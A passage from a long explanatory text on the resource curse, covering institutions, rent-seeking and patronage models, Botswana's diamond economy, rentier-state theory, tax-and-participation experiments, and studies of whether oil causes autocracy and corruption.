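Venezuela and Gabon are in the "better" half of the 42 countries, although few people would call their institutions good. The dividing line falls between the Dominican Republic, at 0.45, and Tunisia, at 0.46, so the better half also includes Madagascar and Tanzania. Botswana, which Mehlum and colleagues use as an example, is in neither half, because its resource exports were only 5% of income in 1970, before it had much diamond income.

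Malaysia has a great deal of influence on the result for the better half. It had the largest resource exports in that group, at 37% of income, and grew by 4.5% a year. In the data that Mehlum and colleagues print, the better half's slope is about −1 with Malaysia and about −7 without it, which is close to the slope for the worse half. (With only 20 countries left, a slope of −7 is not significant either, at a t-statistic of −1.6.)

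Mehlum and colleagues also ran the full regression on the countries that Sachs and Warner used, which exclude Malaysia, and with a rule-of-law score from 0 to 6 in place of their index. Better institutions again reduced the harm, but by these estimates even a country with the top score would grow 0.46 percentage points a year more slowly for every extra 10% of GDP in resource exports. When they instead left out African countries, the interaction term was no longer statistically significant (t = 1.84).

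The scores may also partly reflect growth. The rule-of-law score dates from 1982, the middle of the period whose growth it is supposed to explain, and an analyst who sees a country in crisis may rate its courts lower. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik acknowledge this problem in a companion paper, *Cursed by resources or institutions?* (2005), and add that the scores change suspiciously fast, since institutions change slowly. They also note that if resources make bad institutions worse, countries with both lose twice.

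Mehlum and colleagues cite work by Boschini, Pettersson and Roine, who tried to address the problem by using instrumental variables for institutions. They still found a strong interaction when they used latitude and the share of people speaking a European language as instruments. When they used the death rates of early European settlers, which are available for fewer countries, some of the estimates became insignificant.

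Mehlum and colleagues take their result as evidence against Dutch disease, since a strong currency should hurt factories whether or not the courts are honest. This is a good argument, but it does not show that grabbing is the cause. Countries with weak institutions also tend to have the unstable growth that van der Ploeg and Poelhekke blamed for much of the harm, and the largest gains Smith found were in poorer countries, which usually have weak institutions. The data therefore support the claim that good institutions reduce the harm from resources better than the claim that they eliminate it.

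### The voracity effect

Powerful groups such as provinces, unions and state companies compete for rent, as entrepreneurs do. In 1999 the economists Aaron Tornell and Philip Lane argued that when a few such groups can all draw on the public treasury and none can stop the others, they respond to a windfall by taking out more than it added. They called this the "voracity effect".

Suppose three groups share a national pot that earns 12% a year. Each can also move money into a private account abroad, where it earns only 4% but the others can't touch it. Takings settle where a dollar left in the pot earns a group as much as a dollar abroad. This happens when 12% minus what the other two groups take equals 4%, so each group takes 4% of the pot a year. Together they take 12%, which is all the pot earns, so it doesn't grow.

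Then the oil price rises and the pot earns 18% a year. Each group now takes more, until 18% minus what the other two take is again 4%. This happens when each takes 7%. Together they take 21%, so the pot shrinks by 3% a year even though it earns more than before.

With ten groups instead of three, total takings would rise from 8.9% to 15.6%, and the pot would still grow, but by 2.4% a year instead of 3.1%. The effect is strongest when a few groups share power, and a single ruler has no rivals to race against.

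Tornell and Lane used this to explain why Nigeria, Venezuela and Mexico did so badly after their oil windfalls. Government spending rose sharply in these countries, but a government with no rival groups to satisfy would also have overspent if it wrongly expected high prices to last. A better test would be whether spending rises most in countries where a few groups share power.

### Public jobs in return for support

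Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2005), in *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse*, criticize models of this kind for leaving out politicians and treating the state as if it only added up the demands of interest groups. In their own model, a president controls the oil and wants to stay in office. Before an election he decides how much oil to sell and how many people to put on the public payroll, and he keeps whatever money is left.

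In a simpler version that Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2013) published later, also called *Political foundations of the resource curse*, he chooses these to maximise

p₁e − WG + Π(G) × [p₂S(e) − WG]

Here e is the oil he sells before the election at price p₁, and S(e) is the oil left to sell afterwards at price p₂. G is the number of people he hires, W is their wage, and Π(G) is his chance of winning, which rises with G. Public employees produce less than they would in private firms, so each extra public job lowers the country's output.

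A president who may lose the next election tends to sell oil too soon. Suppose a barrel sells for $60 now and would sell for $80 after the election. The country should wait, but a president with a 60% chance of winning values the later sale at only $48, so he sells now.

If both prices rise by half, to $90 and $120, and stay there, holding office is worth more, so he hires more people and raises his chance of winning to 80%. Waiting is now worth $96 to him, more than the $90 he would get by selling today, so he leaves the barrel in the ground. A lasting boom therefore makes him manage the oil better and the rest of the economy worse. A boom he expects to end soon has the opposite effect. He sells oil while the price is high, and he hires fewer people because less oil is left to fight for.

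Whether the country gains overall depends on how easily politicians can trade jobs for votes. If officials have to hire on merit, extra oil adds to national income. The same reasoning applies to dictators, who also need supporters.

Politicians could hand out cash instead, but voters have little reason to trust a promise to pay them after the election. A job starts before polling day and is hard to take back. One salary may also win the votes of a whole family.

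Zambia, which depended on copper, is the clearest case that Robinson and colleagues collected. President Kenneth Kaunda banned rival parties in 1972, and by 1985 his party filled more than 40,000 local posts in Lusaka. From 1966 to 1980, public employment grew by an average of 7.2% a year while private employment shrank by 6.2% a year. At those rates, public employment would have grown to more than two and a half times its size, and private employment would have fallen by about 60%. In Trinidad and Tobago, the public wage bill roughly quadrupled between 1978 and 1982, during the second oil boom.

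These figures show that governments hired heavily, but not that they did it to win votes. In a country without unemployment benefits, a public job is also one of the few ways to give ordinary people a share of the oil money.

Indonesia is an awkward case for the theory. It scored only 0.37 on the institutions index, yet it grew by 4.7% a year from 1965 to 1990 and managed its oil booms more cautiously than most. Robinson and colleagues point out that its dictator, Suharto, staffed the economic ministries with Berkeley-trained economists chosen on merit. That may well be the reason, but the theory is hard to disprove if its supporters can switch to another measure of institutions whenever the usual one doesn't fit.

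In the 2013 paper, Robinson and colleagues admitted an error in how their original model treated the cost of firing public employees. With the error corrected, the model no longer explained why a president who wins does not fire the people he hired. The simpler version assumes that he keeps them and reaches the same conclusions.

### Botswana

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001), in *An African Success Story*, tried to explain how diamond-rich Botswana avoided the resource curse. When the country became independent in 1966, it had 12 kilometres of paved road and 22 university graduates. From 1965 to 1998, its income per person grew by 7.7% a year. Its government was large, spending about 40% of GDP, but it put the diamond money into roads, schools and health.

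Acemoglu and colleagues trace this to institutions that existed before diamonds were discovered. The Tswana, the country's main people, had a public assembly called the kgotla, where ordinary men could criticise the chief. Britain wanted the territory mainly as a route to the interior and did little there, so these customs survived. In Lesotho, whose people had the same culture and similar institutions, war and colonial rule strengthened the chiefs, and politics became much less stable.

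Botswana's new rulers also gained from sensible policy. As many as two thirds of the early members of parliament owned medium or large herds of cattle, and beef was the main export. These members therefore had good reason to keep the currency from becoming too strong and to pay ranchers a fair price. Many other African governments let their currencies become too strong and underpaid their farmers.

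Botswana's first president, Seretse Khama, made it harder to fight over the diamonds. A 1967 law transferred mineral rights from the tribes to the state, even though the main mines were on the land of the Bangwato, whose hereditary chief he had been. In 1975 the government renegotiated its agreement with the diamond company De Beers and secured half of the profits. When the country could not sell any diamonds for six months in the early 1980s, the government did not have to cut spending.

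The ruling party did use public money to win support. After losing ground in the 1969 election, it launched a large programme of rural building before the next one. But the programme left the country with roads and clinics, whereas Kaunda's party offices produced very little.

The order of events is the strongest part of this account. Botswana had an accountable government and a competent civil service before diamond income became large in the mid-1970s, so the diamonds can't have created them. Acemoglu and colleagues think the diamonds did strengthen them later, because so many people shared in the income that nobody wanted to change the system.

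They call the explanation a conjecture, however, and say they cannot test it statistically. It combines about five causes to explain one country, so it would be hard to show that any of them was unnecessary. They do show that Botswana's income was about what its protection of property would predict, but they measured that protection between 1985 and 1995, after two decades of rapid growth. *Botswana as a Role Model for Country Success*, a later working paper, traces the same explanation through 200 years of Tswana history.

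Botswana was not a success for everyone. Its income inequality was as high as South Africa's, and the government treated minorities such as the San harshly. Perhaps 25 to 30% of adults had HIV when Acemoglu and colleagues wrote. The same party had won every election by then, so nobody knew whether it would give up power if it lost. It did so peacefully after losing in October 2024.

By then the diamond market was in trouble. Weak demand and lower output made Botswana's economy shrink for two years, according to Weekend Post's *Will Rising Diamond Sales Slow Botswana’s Economic Diversification Drive?* (2026). The government expected a deficit of 26.35 billion pula for the year to March 2027. In September 2026 it cut this forecast to 9.26 billion, or 3.1% of GDP (Masendu 2026, *Botswana cuts deficit forecast after revenue boost*). The improvement came from spending restraint and an unexpectedly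 large payment from the central bank.

Rent-seeking does not explain this slump, since Botswana had avoided fighting over its diamonds. But it had found little else to sell, and manufacturing was still only about 5% of GDP when Acemoglu and colleagues wrote. Good institutions can protect resource income from theft but not from a fall in prices.

Botswana's economy grew by 8.7% in the second quarter of 2026, its fastest rate in nearly five years, driven by the diamond mines (Lute, 2026, *Diamonds light the way again as economy roars back!*). In November the finance minister was still blaming the budget's problems largely on lost diamond revenue, and allAfrica's *Botswana* (2026) reports that the government wants its next budget to begin moving the country away from diamonds.

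## The rentier state: governments that do not need to tax

Botswana's leaders had to keep winning elections, even though diamonds paid for much of what their government did. Few governments that depend on resource income have to do the same, and one explanation is that they don't need their people's money. A king who wants taxes has to get thousands of people to pay, and they may want something in return, but he can avoid this if he has an oilfield and keeps selling oil.

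The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy wrote about rentier states in a 1970 essay on Iran, where he thought growth had come from different sources since the mid-1950s. In 1987 the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi and the Italian political scientist Giacomo Luciani edited a book that applied the idea to the Arab oil exporters.

In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) calls a country a rentier state only if rent dominates its economy, few of its people produce that rent, and the government receives most of it. Much of the rent must also come from abroad, because rent that people in one country pay each other depends on productive industry at home. A country that lives on tourism doesn't qualify if most of its people work for the income. The Arab oil states qualified because oil brought in more than 90% of their budget revenue but employed no more than 3% of their workers. Luciani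 called such states "allocative", because their main job is to hand out money, and contrasted them with "productive" states that tax their own economies.

### Taxes, favours and force

The theory combines several independent claims. The best known is that people who pay little tax demand little say in government. Beblawi links this to the slogan "no taxation without representation". Historians have similarly argued that early modern European rulers who needed taxes to fight wars made concessions to taxpayers.

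Governments can also use rent to buy support. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began using state money to buy land from leading families at prices that had little to do with its market value, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) later did the same. Gulf citizens could expect a government job, and they could charge foreigners for the use of their names because the law restricted many trades to nationals. When Kuwait's unofficial stock market crashed in 1982, the government compensated investors it classed as small, meaning anyone with claims of up to 2 million dinars ($6.75 million).

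A ruler can also spend oil money on police and soldiers. Favours and force may keep him in power even if people badly want a say, so these explanations don't depend on the claim about taxes. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014), in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, note that researchers distinguish the theory's "demand side", what citizens ask for, from its "supply side", what rulers can do with the money.

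In *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997), the American political scientist Terry Lynn Karl emphasised oil's effect on the state itself. She compared Venezuela with Iran, Nigeria, Algeria and Indonesia, which had little in common except oil but made similar choices in the booms of the 1970s and ran into similar trouble. In many oil countries the money arrived while people were still building a modern state. Their rulers bargained with foreign oil companies instead of with taxpayers, and had little reason to build the offices needed to assess and collect taxes. When oil prices fell, these governments had no other large source of income, but they could borrow against the oil. *The Perils of the Petro-State* (Karl, 1999) argues that this let them put off reforms for longer than other poor countries could.

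A 2012 reform in Colombia provided a small test of the claim that resource income discourages taxing. It took royalties from some municipalities and gave them to others. Those that lost money collected more tax, though not enough to make up the loss, and those that gained collected less.

In most of the countries Karl studied, the support that governments bought with oil money didn't last. The Shah of Iran fell in 1979, when oil money was plentiful. By the 1990s, Karl writes, severe political disruption had hit every major oil producer in the developing world except Indonesia and the thinly populated Arab states. Indonesia's Suharto fell later, in 1998. Gulf rulers with few citizens could give each one far more than the Shah could.

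### Why would a ruler neglect his people?

Having oil does not by itself remove a ruler's reasons to educate his people or keep them healthy, though some writers argue that it does.

Suppose that $1 spent on schools raises people's future earnings by b dollars, in today's money, and that taxes take a share τ of the increase. The ruler gets back τb, so the schools pay for themselves if τb is more than 1. If b is 5 and the tax rate is 30%, he gets back $1.50. A ruler with $50 billion a year from oil gets the same $1.50, because oil income doesn't affect this return. The oil income may even make him more likely to build the schools, because he can pay for them without borrowing.

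The argument therefore needs another premise, and authors differ on what it is. In 1980 the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan made an argument close to the calculation above, showing that even a government interested only in revenue will provide public goods if these increase what it can tax. Other writers add that taxing requires political concessions. In a 1985 model by Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien, a government has to give taxpayers policies they like, especially if they can move their assets out of its reach. A ruler with plenty of oil can avoid these concessions by not taxing at all, and then the schools bring him no tax revenue.

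Even if a tax causes unrest, oil income alone doesn't give a ruler a reason to drop it. Suppose the tax would raise $4 billion and the ruler would pay $3 billion to avoid the unrest. He gains $1 billion by taxing, whether or not he has oil. He drops the tax only if extra money means less to him once he is rich, so that he would now pay, say, $6 billion to avoid the same unrest. This assumption is plausible, but Beblawi and Karl describe the result without stating it.

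In Karl's account of missing tax offices, by contrast, the tax rate is low because the state can't collect more. In Sachs and Warner's model of schooling, oil lowers b instead, by drawing young people into service jobs.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argues that educated people can threaten a ruler, because the schools, roads and civil liberties that make people more productive also help opponents meet and organise. An autocrat who needs the loyalty of only a small group can buy it with oil money and leave everyone else poor. Bueno de Mesquita cites Ghana and Taiwan as places where rulers allowed more democracy because they needed productive citizens.

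Here oil does affect the decision, because it makes power more valuable to the ruler, so he has more to lose. Suppose $1 billion spent on schools brings back $1.5 billion in tax, a gain of $0.5 billion, but makes him two percentage points more likely to lose power. If power is worth $10 billion to him, the added risk costs him $0.2 billion and he still builds the schools. If oil makes power worth $50 billion, the risk costs him $1 billion and he doesn't. The table also shows the case where schools please people and make him two points less likely to lose power.

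| | Power worth $10bn | Power worth $50bn |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tax minus cost of schools | +$0.5bn | +$0.5bn |
| Change in risk, if schools help opponents | −$0.2bn | −$1.0bn |
| **Total** | **+$0.3bn** | **−$0.5bn** |
| Change in risk, if schools win support | +$0.2bn | +$1.0bn |
| **Total** | **+$0.7bn** | **+$1.5bn** |

If building schools wins a ruler support, oil income makes him more eager to build them. Whether oil income leads him to neglect the public therefore depends on what he fears, and the same is true when writers apply the argument to income from AI.

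### Do people who pay tax demand more?

Comparing countries is a poor way to test whether taxes make people demand a say, so researchers have run experiments within single countries.

In 2016 the provincial government of Kasaï Central, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, began its first serious attempt to collect property tax in the city of Kananga. It chose at random which of 356 neighbourhoods its collectors would visit first, going door to door to ask owners to pay. Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), found that the visits raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. The government also held public meetings and let people hand in written assessments of its work. Residents of the visited neighbourhoods were about five percentage points, or 31%, more likely to attend a meeting or hand in an assessment. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's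 household income in travel and lost time. The effect showed no sign of fading after an average of eight months.

People who paid were no more likely to take part than people who didn't. This suggests that people speak up because the government wants their money, even before they pay. Many used the meetings to bargain. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" The experiment measured what people asked for, so it doesn't show that the government gave them anything.

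The study also tested an extreme case, because most residents had never dealt with a tax collector. The International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) points out that the results don't show how people react to further taxes once they are used to paying. Three quarters of those at the public meetings were men, so women who faced the tax had less chance to bargain over it.

Shortly before an election in 2010, Laura Paler ran an experiment in Blora, an oil-rich district of Indonesia, in which 1,863 adults from 93 villages took part in a campaign about the district's budget (Paler 2012, *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*). Some paid a simulated tax and heard how much of the budget came from taxes. The others paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls such as oil. The simulated tax made people five percentage points more willing to monitor the budget.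 It also made them six points more likely to use a postcard to tell the district's head that they were dissatisfied. It didn't make them more likely to send a postcard of any kind, or to take part in politics in other ways.

These effects are small, but an imaginary tax is much milder than a real one. Researchers later reran the data and code for Paler's published article and reproduced seven of its eight claims, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of repeated studies.

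Paler also told some people how the district had actually spent its money. This made them 44 points more likely to decide that the government had performed worse than they had thought, and the effect was at least as large in the windfall group as among those who had paid the simulated tax. People may therefore care about misspent oil money if they see the accounts, which a government could publish without raising taxes.

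Psychologists have found that people mind losing $100 more than failing to gain $100. Citizens feel a loss when officials steal their taxes, whereas they never had the oil money. Martin found support for this explanation in experiments in Uganda, where taxation made politically active people more willing to punish corruption. Weigel's result fits it less well, because only the payers in Kananga had lost money.

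### Taxes and royalties in Colombia

*Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (Martinez 2025) studies how Colombian municipalities use oil royalties and property taxes. A national agency revalues property in different municipalities at different times, which sharply raises their tax income for reasons unrelated to local politics. Royalties rise and fall with the world oil price, which Colombia is too small to affect. Martinez could therefore compare the effects of extra money from each source.

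The law required municipalities to spend royalties on education, health and water until they reached certain targets, so services in these areas should have improved most when royalties rose. They improved more when taxes rose. In an earlier version, Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, put the effect of taxes on services at ten or more times that of the same amount in royalties, which was close to zero. Extra taxes increased school enrolment and improved the water. Extra royalties made it more likely that a watchdog agency would prosecute the mayor and remove him from office. In the published version, extra taxes made prosecution less likely. (The earlier draft had found a fall too small to distinguish from chance.)

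Mayors may spend income better when it lasts, and a rise in property values lasts, whereas a high oil price may not. In Indonesia, a permanent increase in a general grant from the central government improved local services by 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for a temporary increase in the oil and gas grant. Neither grant was a local tax, so local taxation can't explain that difference. Martínez found that slower or more cautious spending of royalties couldn't explain the gap he found. He also found no improvements over seven years in municipalities with oil royalties.

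Norway is a counterexample. Martínez cites a study that found hydropower income reduced the efficiency of Norwegian municipalities less than other extra revenue did. Norwegian voters may watch public money closely wherever it comes from.

### Taxes and democracy across countries

Prichard and colleagues compared 159 countries between 1990 and 2010. They built a new dataset because international figures often combine taxes on oil companies with taxes on everyone else. In 29 countries, less than 60% of government revenue came from taxes outside the resource industries. Of these, only Botswana, Timor-Leste and Venezuela counted as democracies, even by the study's very lenient standard.

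An early version of *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2018) found that countries whose governments had more non-tax income, which is mostly resource income, were consistently less democratic, even when each country was compared with itself over time. Higher taxes did not consistently go with more democracy, as would be expected if untaxed citizens simply lacked a reason to ask for a say. The pattern fits better with rulers using the money to buy support or repress opponents. The 2018 version found that the effect builds up over the long term and comes more from oil than from minerals, because governments capture more of the income from oil. Other studies disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all.

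### The Gulf states

The Gulf monarchies provided free or nearly free public services, which Beblawi describes as "usually adequate, sometimes excellent". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that rulers with oil neglect their people. The bottom half of the table above can explain it, since a ruler who has a lot to lose may spend heavily to keep his citizens content. But this generosity had limits for the foreigners who did much of the productive work, and Beblawi notes that governments restricted them more tightly as oil income grew in the 1970s.

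The Gulf governments have also begun to tax. Saudi Arabia and the UAE introduced a value-added tax (VAT) of 5% on most goods and services in January 2018, and Bahrain and Oman followed in 2019 and 2021. To help with the higher prices, the Saudi king gave state employees an extra 1,000 riyals a month. After oil prices collapsed in 2020, the government stopped this payment and tripled the tax to 15%. Bahrain doubled its rate to 10% in 2022, and the UAE began taxing company profits at 9% in 2023. Oil once supplied more than 90% of Saudi government revenue, but by 2024 about 40% came from other sources.

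Citizens have not gained a say in return. The Saudi king still appoints the members of the country's consultative council. Qatar held its first elections for a similar council in 2021 and abolished them in 2024. Kuwait had the most powerful parliament in the Gulf, and its members resisted VAT, so Kuwaitis paid the least tax in the region. The emir suspended the parliament in May 2024 for up to four years.

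A few years may be too short for the effect to appear, since Prichard and colleagues found a slow relationship. VAT is also less noticeable than a tax that people pay directly, because shops include it in their prices. In the UAE, where about nine in ten residents are foreigners, most people who pay VAT can't vote and may lose their right to stay if they protest.

Oman has gone furthest of the Gulf monarchies towards taxing people directly. In June 2025 the sultan decreed a 5% tax on personal income above 42,000 rials (about $109,000) a year, starting in 2028. None of the others had a general income tax at the time. The government expected the tax to affect only about 1% of the population.

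## Whether resource wealth causes autocracy and corruption

The Gulf monarchies have a lot of oil and almost no democracy, but they also share a religion, a colonial past and a tradition of royal rule. To find out whether oil is the reason, researchers have to look at other countries too. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He gave each government a democracy score from 0 to 10 and compared it with the country's fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He controlled for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and its OECD membership.

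Each extra percentage point of GDP that came from fuel exports was associated with a democracy score about 0.035 points lower. For a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, the score would be about 1.5 points lower. Exports of metals and other minerals were associated with similarly lower scores, but exports of food and other farm goods were not. This fits the theory of the rentier state, because farm income mostly goes to private growers and not to the government.

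Oil also raises incomes, and richer countries tend to be more democratic, which offsets some of the harm. Suppose a country of 20 million people with an income of $1,720 per person starts to export $10 billion of oil a year, or $500 per person. Fuel exports are then 500 ÷ 2,220, or 22.5% of GDP, which lowers its democracy score by 0.78 points. The higher income raises the score by 0.24, so the net loss is 0.54. In a country with an income of $8,000 per person, the net loss from the same oil would be only 0.16 points.

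Ross also looked for the reasons for oil's effect. When he controlled for the share of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, incomes and profits, oil's estimated effect shrank by 17%. Government spending accounted for 7% of the effect and military spending for 6%. Most of it remained unexplained.

The result also depended heavily on the Arabian Peninsula. When Ross allowed for its seven states being less democratic for reasons other than oil, the estimated effect of oil fell by 60%, though it was still statistically significant. In a footnote, he reported that oil had no significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time.

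### Each country against its own past

The dispute came to centre on that footnote. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) argued that comparing countries with one another is misleading because they differ in lasting ways that nobody has measured. They collected data from as early as 1800 to test whether individual countries became less democratic as their resource income grew.

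They graphed resource income against democracy for each of 53 countries that relied on resources. The two moved in opposite directions in eight countries, moved together in 19 and showed no clear pattern in the other 26. In a regression on 163 countries from 1800 to 2006, more oil income went with slightly more democracy.

Even with perfect data, comparing countries with each other and comparing them with their own past can give opposite answers about whether oil harms democracy. Suppose an oil country's democracy score rises from 20 out of 100 in 1970 to 30 in 2000 as its oil income grows, while the average for countries without oil rises from 30 to 60.

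| Comparison | Calculation | Apparent effect of oil |
|---|---|---|
| The oil country with the others in 2000 | 30 − 60 | −30 |
| The oil country with its own past | 30 − 20 | +10 |
| Its change with the others' change | 10 − 30 | −20 |

The first comparison mistakenly includes in oil's effect a 10-point gap that already existed in 1970. The second mistakenly includes a trend that raised scores everywhere. The third removes both, but it is right only if the oil country's score would have changed as much as the others' did without oil.

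Comparing a country with its own past can also miss oil's effect on absolute monarchies. A country that was already one before it found oil can't become much less democratic, so the comparison will show no harm even if oil has kept the monarchy in power.

### When governments took over the oil

Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using Haber and Menaldo's own data. They first objected that the 53 graphs had no control group, the mistake in the second row of the table. The objection applies to only about half of Haber and Menaldo's study, since the larger regressions allowed for worldwide trends.

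The second objection was that if oil helps dictators by giving them money to spend, it could not have helped them much before the 1970s. Nobody produced oil before 1860, and no country produced as much as $100 worth per person (in 2007 dollars) until Mexico did in 1918. By 1949 only four countries had reached that level. Even then, a handful of Western companies kept most of the rent. In the 1970s governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, and by one estimate the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974.

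The yearly chance that a dictatorship became a democracy fits this account.

| Yearly oil output per person | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Over $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Over $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship with little or no oil would have a 53% chance of becoming a democracy within 20 years. The chance would be 27% for one that produced more than $100 of oil per person and 14% for one that produced more than $500.

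These are simple averages, so Andersen and Ross also reran Haber and Menaldo's regression, which compares each country with itself over time, and allowed the effect of oil to change after a chosen year. Whichever year they chose between 1982 and 1990, oil was associated with significantly less democracy after that year.

The estimated effect is modest. With the change set at 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowers a country's score by about one point out of 100 within five years. With the change set at 1984, the loss is 4.7 points. (For 1980, the paper gives a smaller long-run loss of 0.6 points, which looks like a slip, since its coefficients imply about 2.5.) The paper treats these figures as too low because they average dictatorships, where oil matters, with democracies, where it doesn't.

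Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove that government control of oil caused the change. Dictatorships fell across Latin America, eastern Europe and Africa in the 1980s and 1990s, and anything else that kept Middle Eastern dictatorships in power during those decades would look like an effect of oil. Of the eleven countries that already produced a lot of oil in 1960, six were in the Gulf: Bahrain, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. The regression does allow for the spread of democracy within each region, which partly addresses this problem.

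### Discoveries and geology

To estimate how oil affects democracy, the economist Kevin Tsui used the date and size of oil discoveries, which depend partly on luck. In *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), he estimated that discovering 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq has, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 points below its trend three decades later, on a 100-point scale. In a summary for non-specialists, he gives a figure of about 15 points for countries that were not democracies, roughly the difference between Bahrain and Saudi Arabia at the time.

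Few countries have close to 100 billion barrels. If the effect is proportional to size, a find of five billion barrels would lower a dictatorship's democracy score by about one point. But the effect was larger where the oil was of high quality and cheap to extract, as one would expect if the rent is what matters, and the estimate nearly doubled when Tsui accounted for these differences.

Tsui's estimates became less precise when he measured oil per person. He suggests that rulers may care about the oil's total value. That fits poorly with the idea that rulers buy off their citizens, because the same oilfield could provide far more for each citizen in a country of one million people than in one of 50 million.

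Oil discoveries depend partly on exploration, so Cassidy used sedimentary basins to predict oil production, as he did in his work on income. His estimates imply that producing ten times as much oil per person between 1966 and 2008 lowered a country's democracy score in 2008 by about 9 points out of 100. The harm fell mainly on countries whose rulers had faced few checks on their power between 1950 and 1965. A rise in production of one standard deviation (about 70 times as much oil) also roughly halved the share of GDP that governments collected in non-oil taxes.

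The type of basin that best predicts oil is common in the Middle East, so it also predicts the Muslim share of a country's population in 1950. When Cassidy held that share constant, oil's estimated effect on democracy shrank and was no longer statistically significant, while its effect on taxes remained.

He also checked whether countries with these basins were already less democratic before the oil industry grew, and found that they were less democratic only after 1940. This supports his method up to a point, but by his own count only three countries produced a significant amount of oil in 1940, so something other than oil, perhaps the Second World War, may explain part of the early gap.

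### Do weak states look harder for oil?

*The Institutions Curse* (Menaldo, 2016) argues that state weakness leads to oil production rather than resulting from it. A government that can't collect taxes or borrow cheaply needs money quickly, so it encourages companies to find and pump oil.

Weak states also deter companies from drilling. Suppose a well costs $100 million to drill and has a one-in-five chance of finding a field worth $600 million to the company. The expected income is $120 million, so the company drills. If there is a one-in-four chance that the government will seize the field, the expected income falls to $90 million, and the company doesn't drill. But a government desperate for money can cut its royalties until the field is worth $700 million to the company. The expected income is then $105 million, so the company drills.

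Evidence on drilling suggests that fear of seizure usually matters more. Cassidy cites research by James Cust and Torfinn Harding, which found that where an oil deposit may lie across a border, companies drilled 95% more exploratory wells on the side with better institutions. Cassidy's own results also support this. Simple comparisons showed less harm from oil than his geological method did, as we would expect if well-governed countries produced more of their oil. Meserve, however, found no predictable link between exploratory drilling and how far a government concentrated power.

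Menaldo's argument is more persuasive for studies that measure dependence, as Ross did in 2001, because weak states tend to have little income besides oil.

### Countries that exist because of oil

Oil's effect on Qatar's government is hard to judge because there is no small Arab monarchy next door that never found oil. Several such monarchies used to exist in southern Arabia. The British-protected Qu'aiti and Kathiri sultanates, for example, had no oil industry, and in 1967 revolutionaries abolished them and made their land part of the new state of South Yemen. The oil producers Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar became independent under their ruling families.

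Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, argue that this spoils studies that compare all the world's countries. Oil helped small monarchies survive as separate states, so the ones without oil are missing from the data. (Survivorship bias is the mistake of studying only the cases that lasted.)

Suppose ten sheikhdoms all have hereditary rulers and five of them find oil. Those five become independent, and bigger neighbours absorb the rest. A researcher who later looks at a list of countries finds five oil states, all autocracies, and no sheikhdoms without oil. Oil may seem to have made the five autocratic, but all ten were autocratic from the start.

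Brunei, on the island of Borneo, may be another example. It stayed out of Malaysia in 1963, when the neighbouring British territories of Sarawak and North Borneo joined, and its sultan still rules by decree. *Colonial origins of the resource curse* traces the connection between Brunei's oil, separate statehood and autocracy back to the start of oil exploration under British rule.

In a later book, Smith and Waldner (2021) conclude that researchers have mistaken events particular to the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide curse. Ross's early result gives this some support, because much of his estimated effect came from the Arabian Peninsula.

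Keeping Qatar's royal family in power is also an effect of oil on democracy, but we can learn little from it about what oil will do to a country such as Guyana, which already had borders and elections when it began pumping oil in 2019. It also doesn't explain why, after 1980, dictatorships that were already independent became democracies less often if they had oil, unless the Gulf states account for most of that difference too.

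### Corruption

Comparisons between countries give weaker evidence about corruption than about democracy. Cassidy estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in oil production made a country about 0.6 points more corrupt on a 0-to-6 scale that a risk-rating firm produces for investors. In a simple comparison, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. The larger estimate also lost its significance when he controlled for the Muslim share of the population.

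Holding income constant can mislead too. Kuwait's oil makes it as rich as some European countries, and its courts and civil service may look weak beside theirs. But without oil it would be much poorer, and poorer countries usually have worse institutions. Alexeev and Conrad found that the link between oil and bad institutions disappeared when they compared countries by the income that factors other than oil would predict.

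Local governments within one country share the same national laws, so comparing them is a fairer test. In Brazil, the federal government gives each municipality money according to its population, and the amount jumps at fixed thresholds. A town with slightly more than 10,188 people receives much more than a town with slightly fewer, although the two are otherwise alike. Fernanda Brollo, Tommaso Nannicini, Roberto Perotti and Guido Tabellini compared towns on either side of such thresholds in a 2013 article. They measured corruption using reports by federal auditors, who chose which towns to visit by lottery.

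A 10% increase in transfers to towns raised the share with serious corruption violations by several percentage points. Mayors of towns that got more money were also more likely to win re-election, and their opponents were less educated.

Brollo and her colleagues explain this with a model in which voters can't see the whole budget. Suppose a mayor has $10 million, and voters will re-elect him if he provides $9 million of services. He can steal the other $1 million. If the budget rises to $11 million and voters don't notice, he can steal $2 million and still satisfy them. Being mayor is now worth more to anyone who wants to steal, so the job attracts worse candidates.

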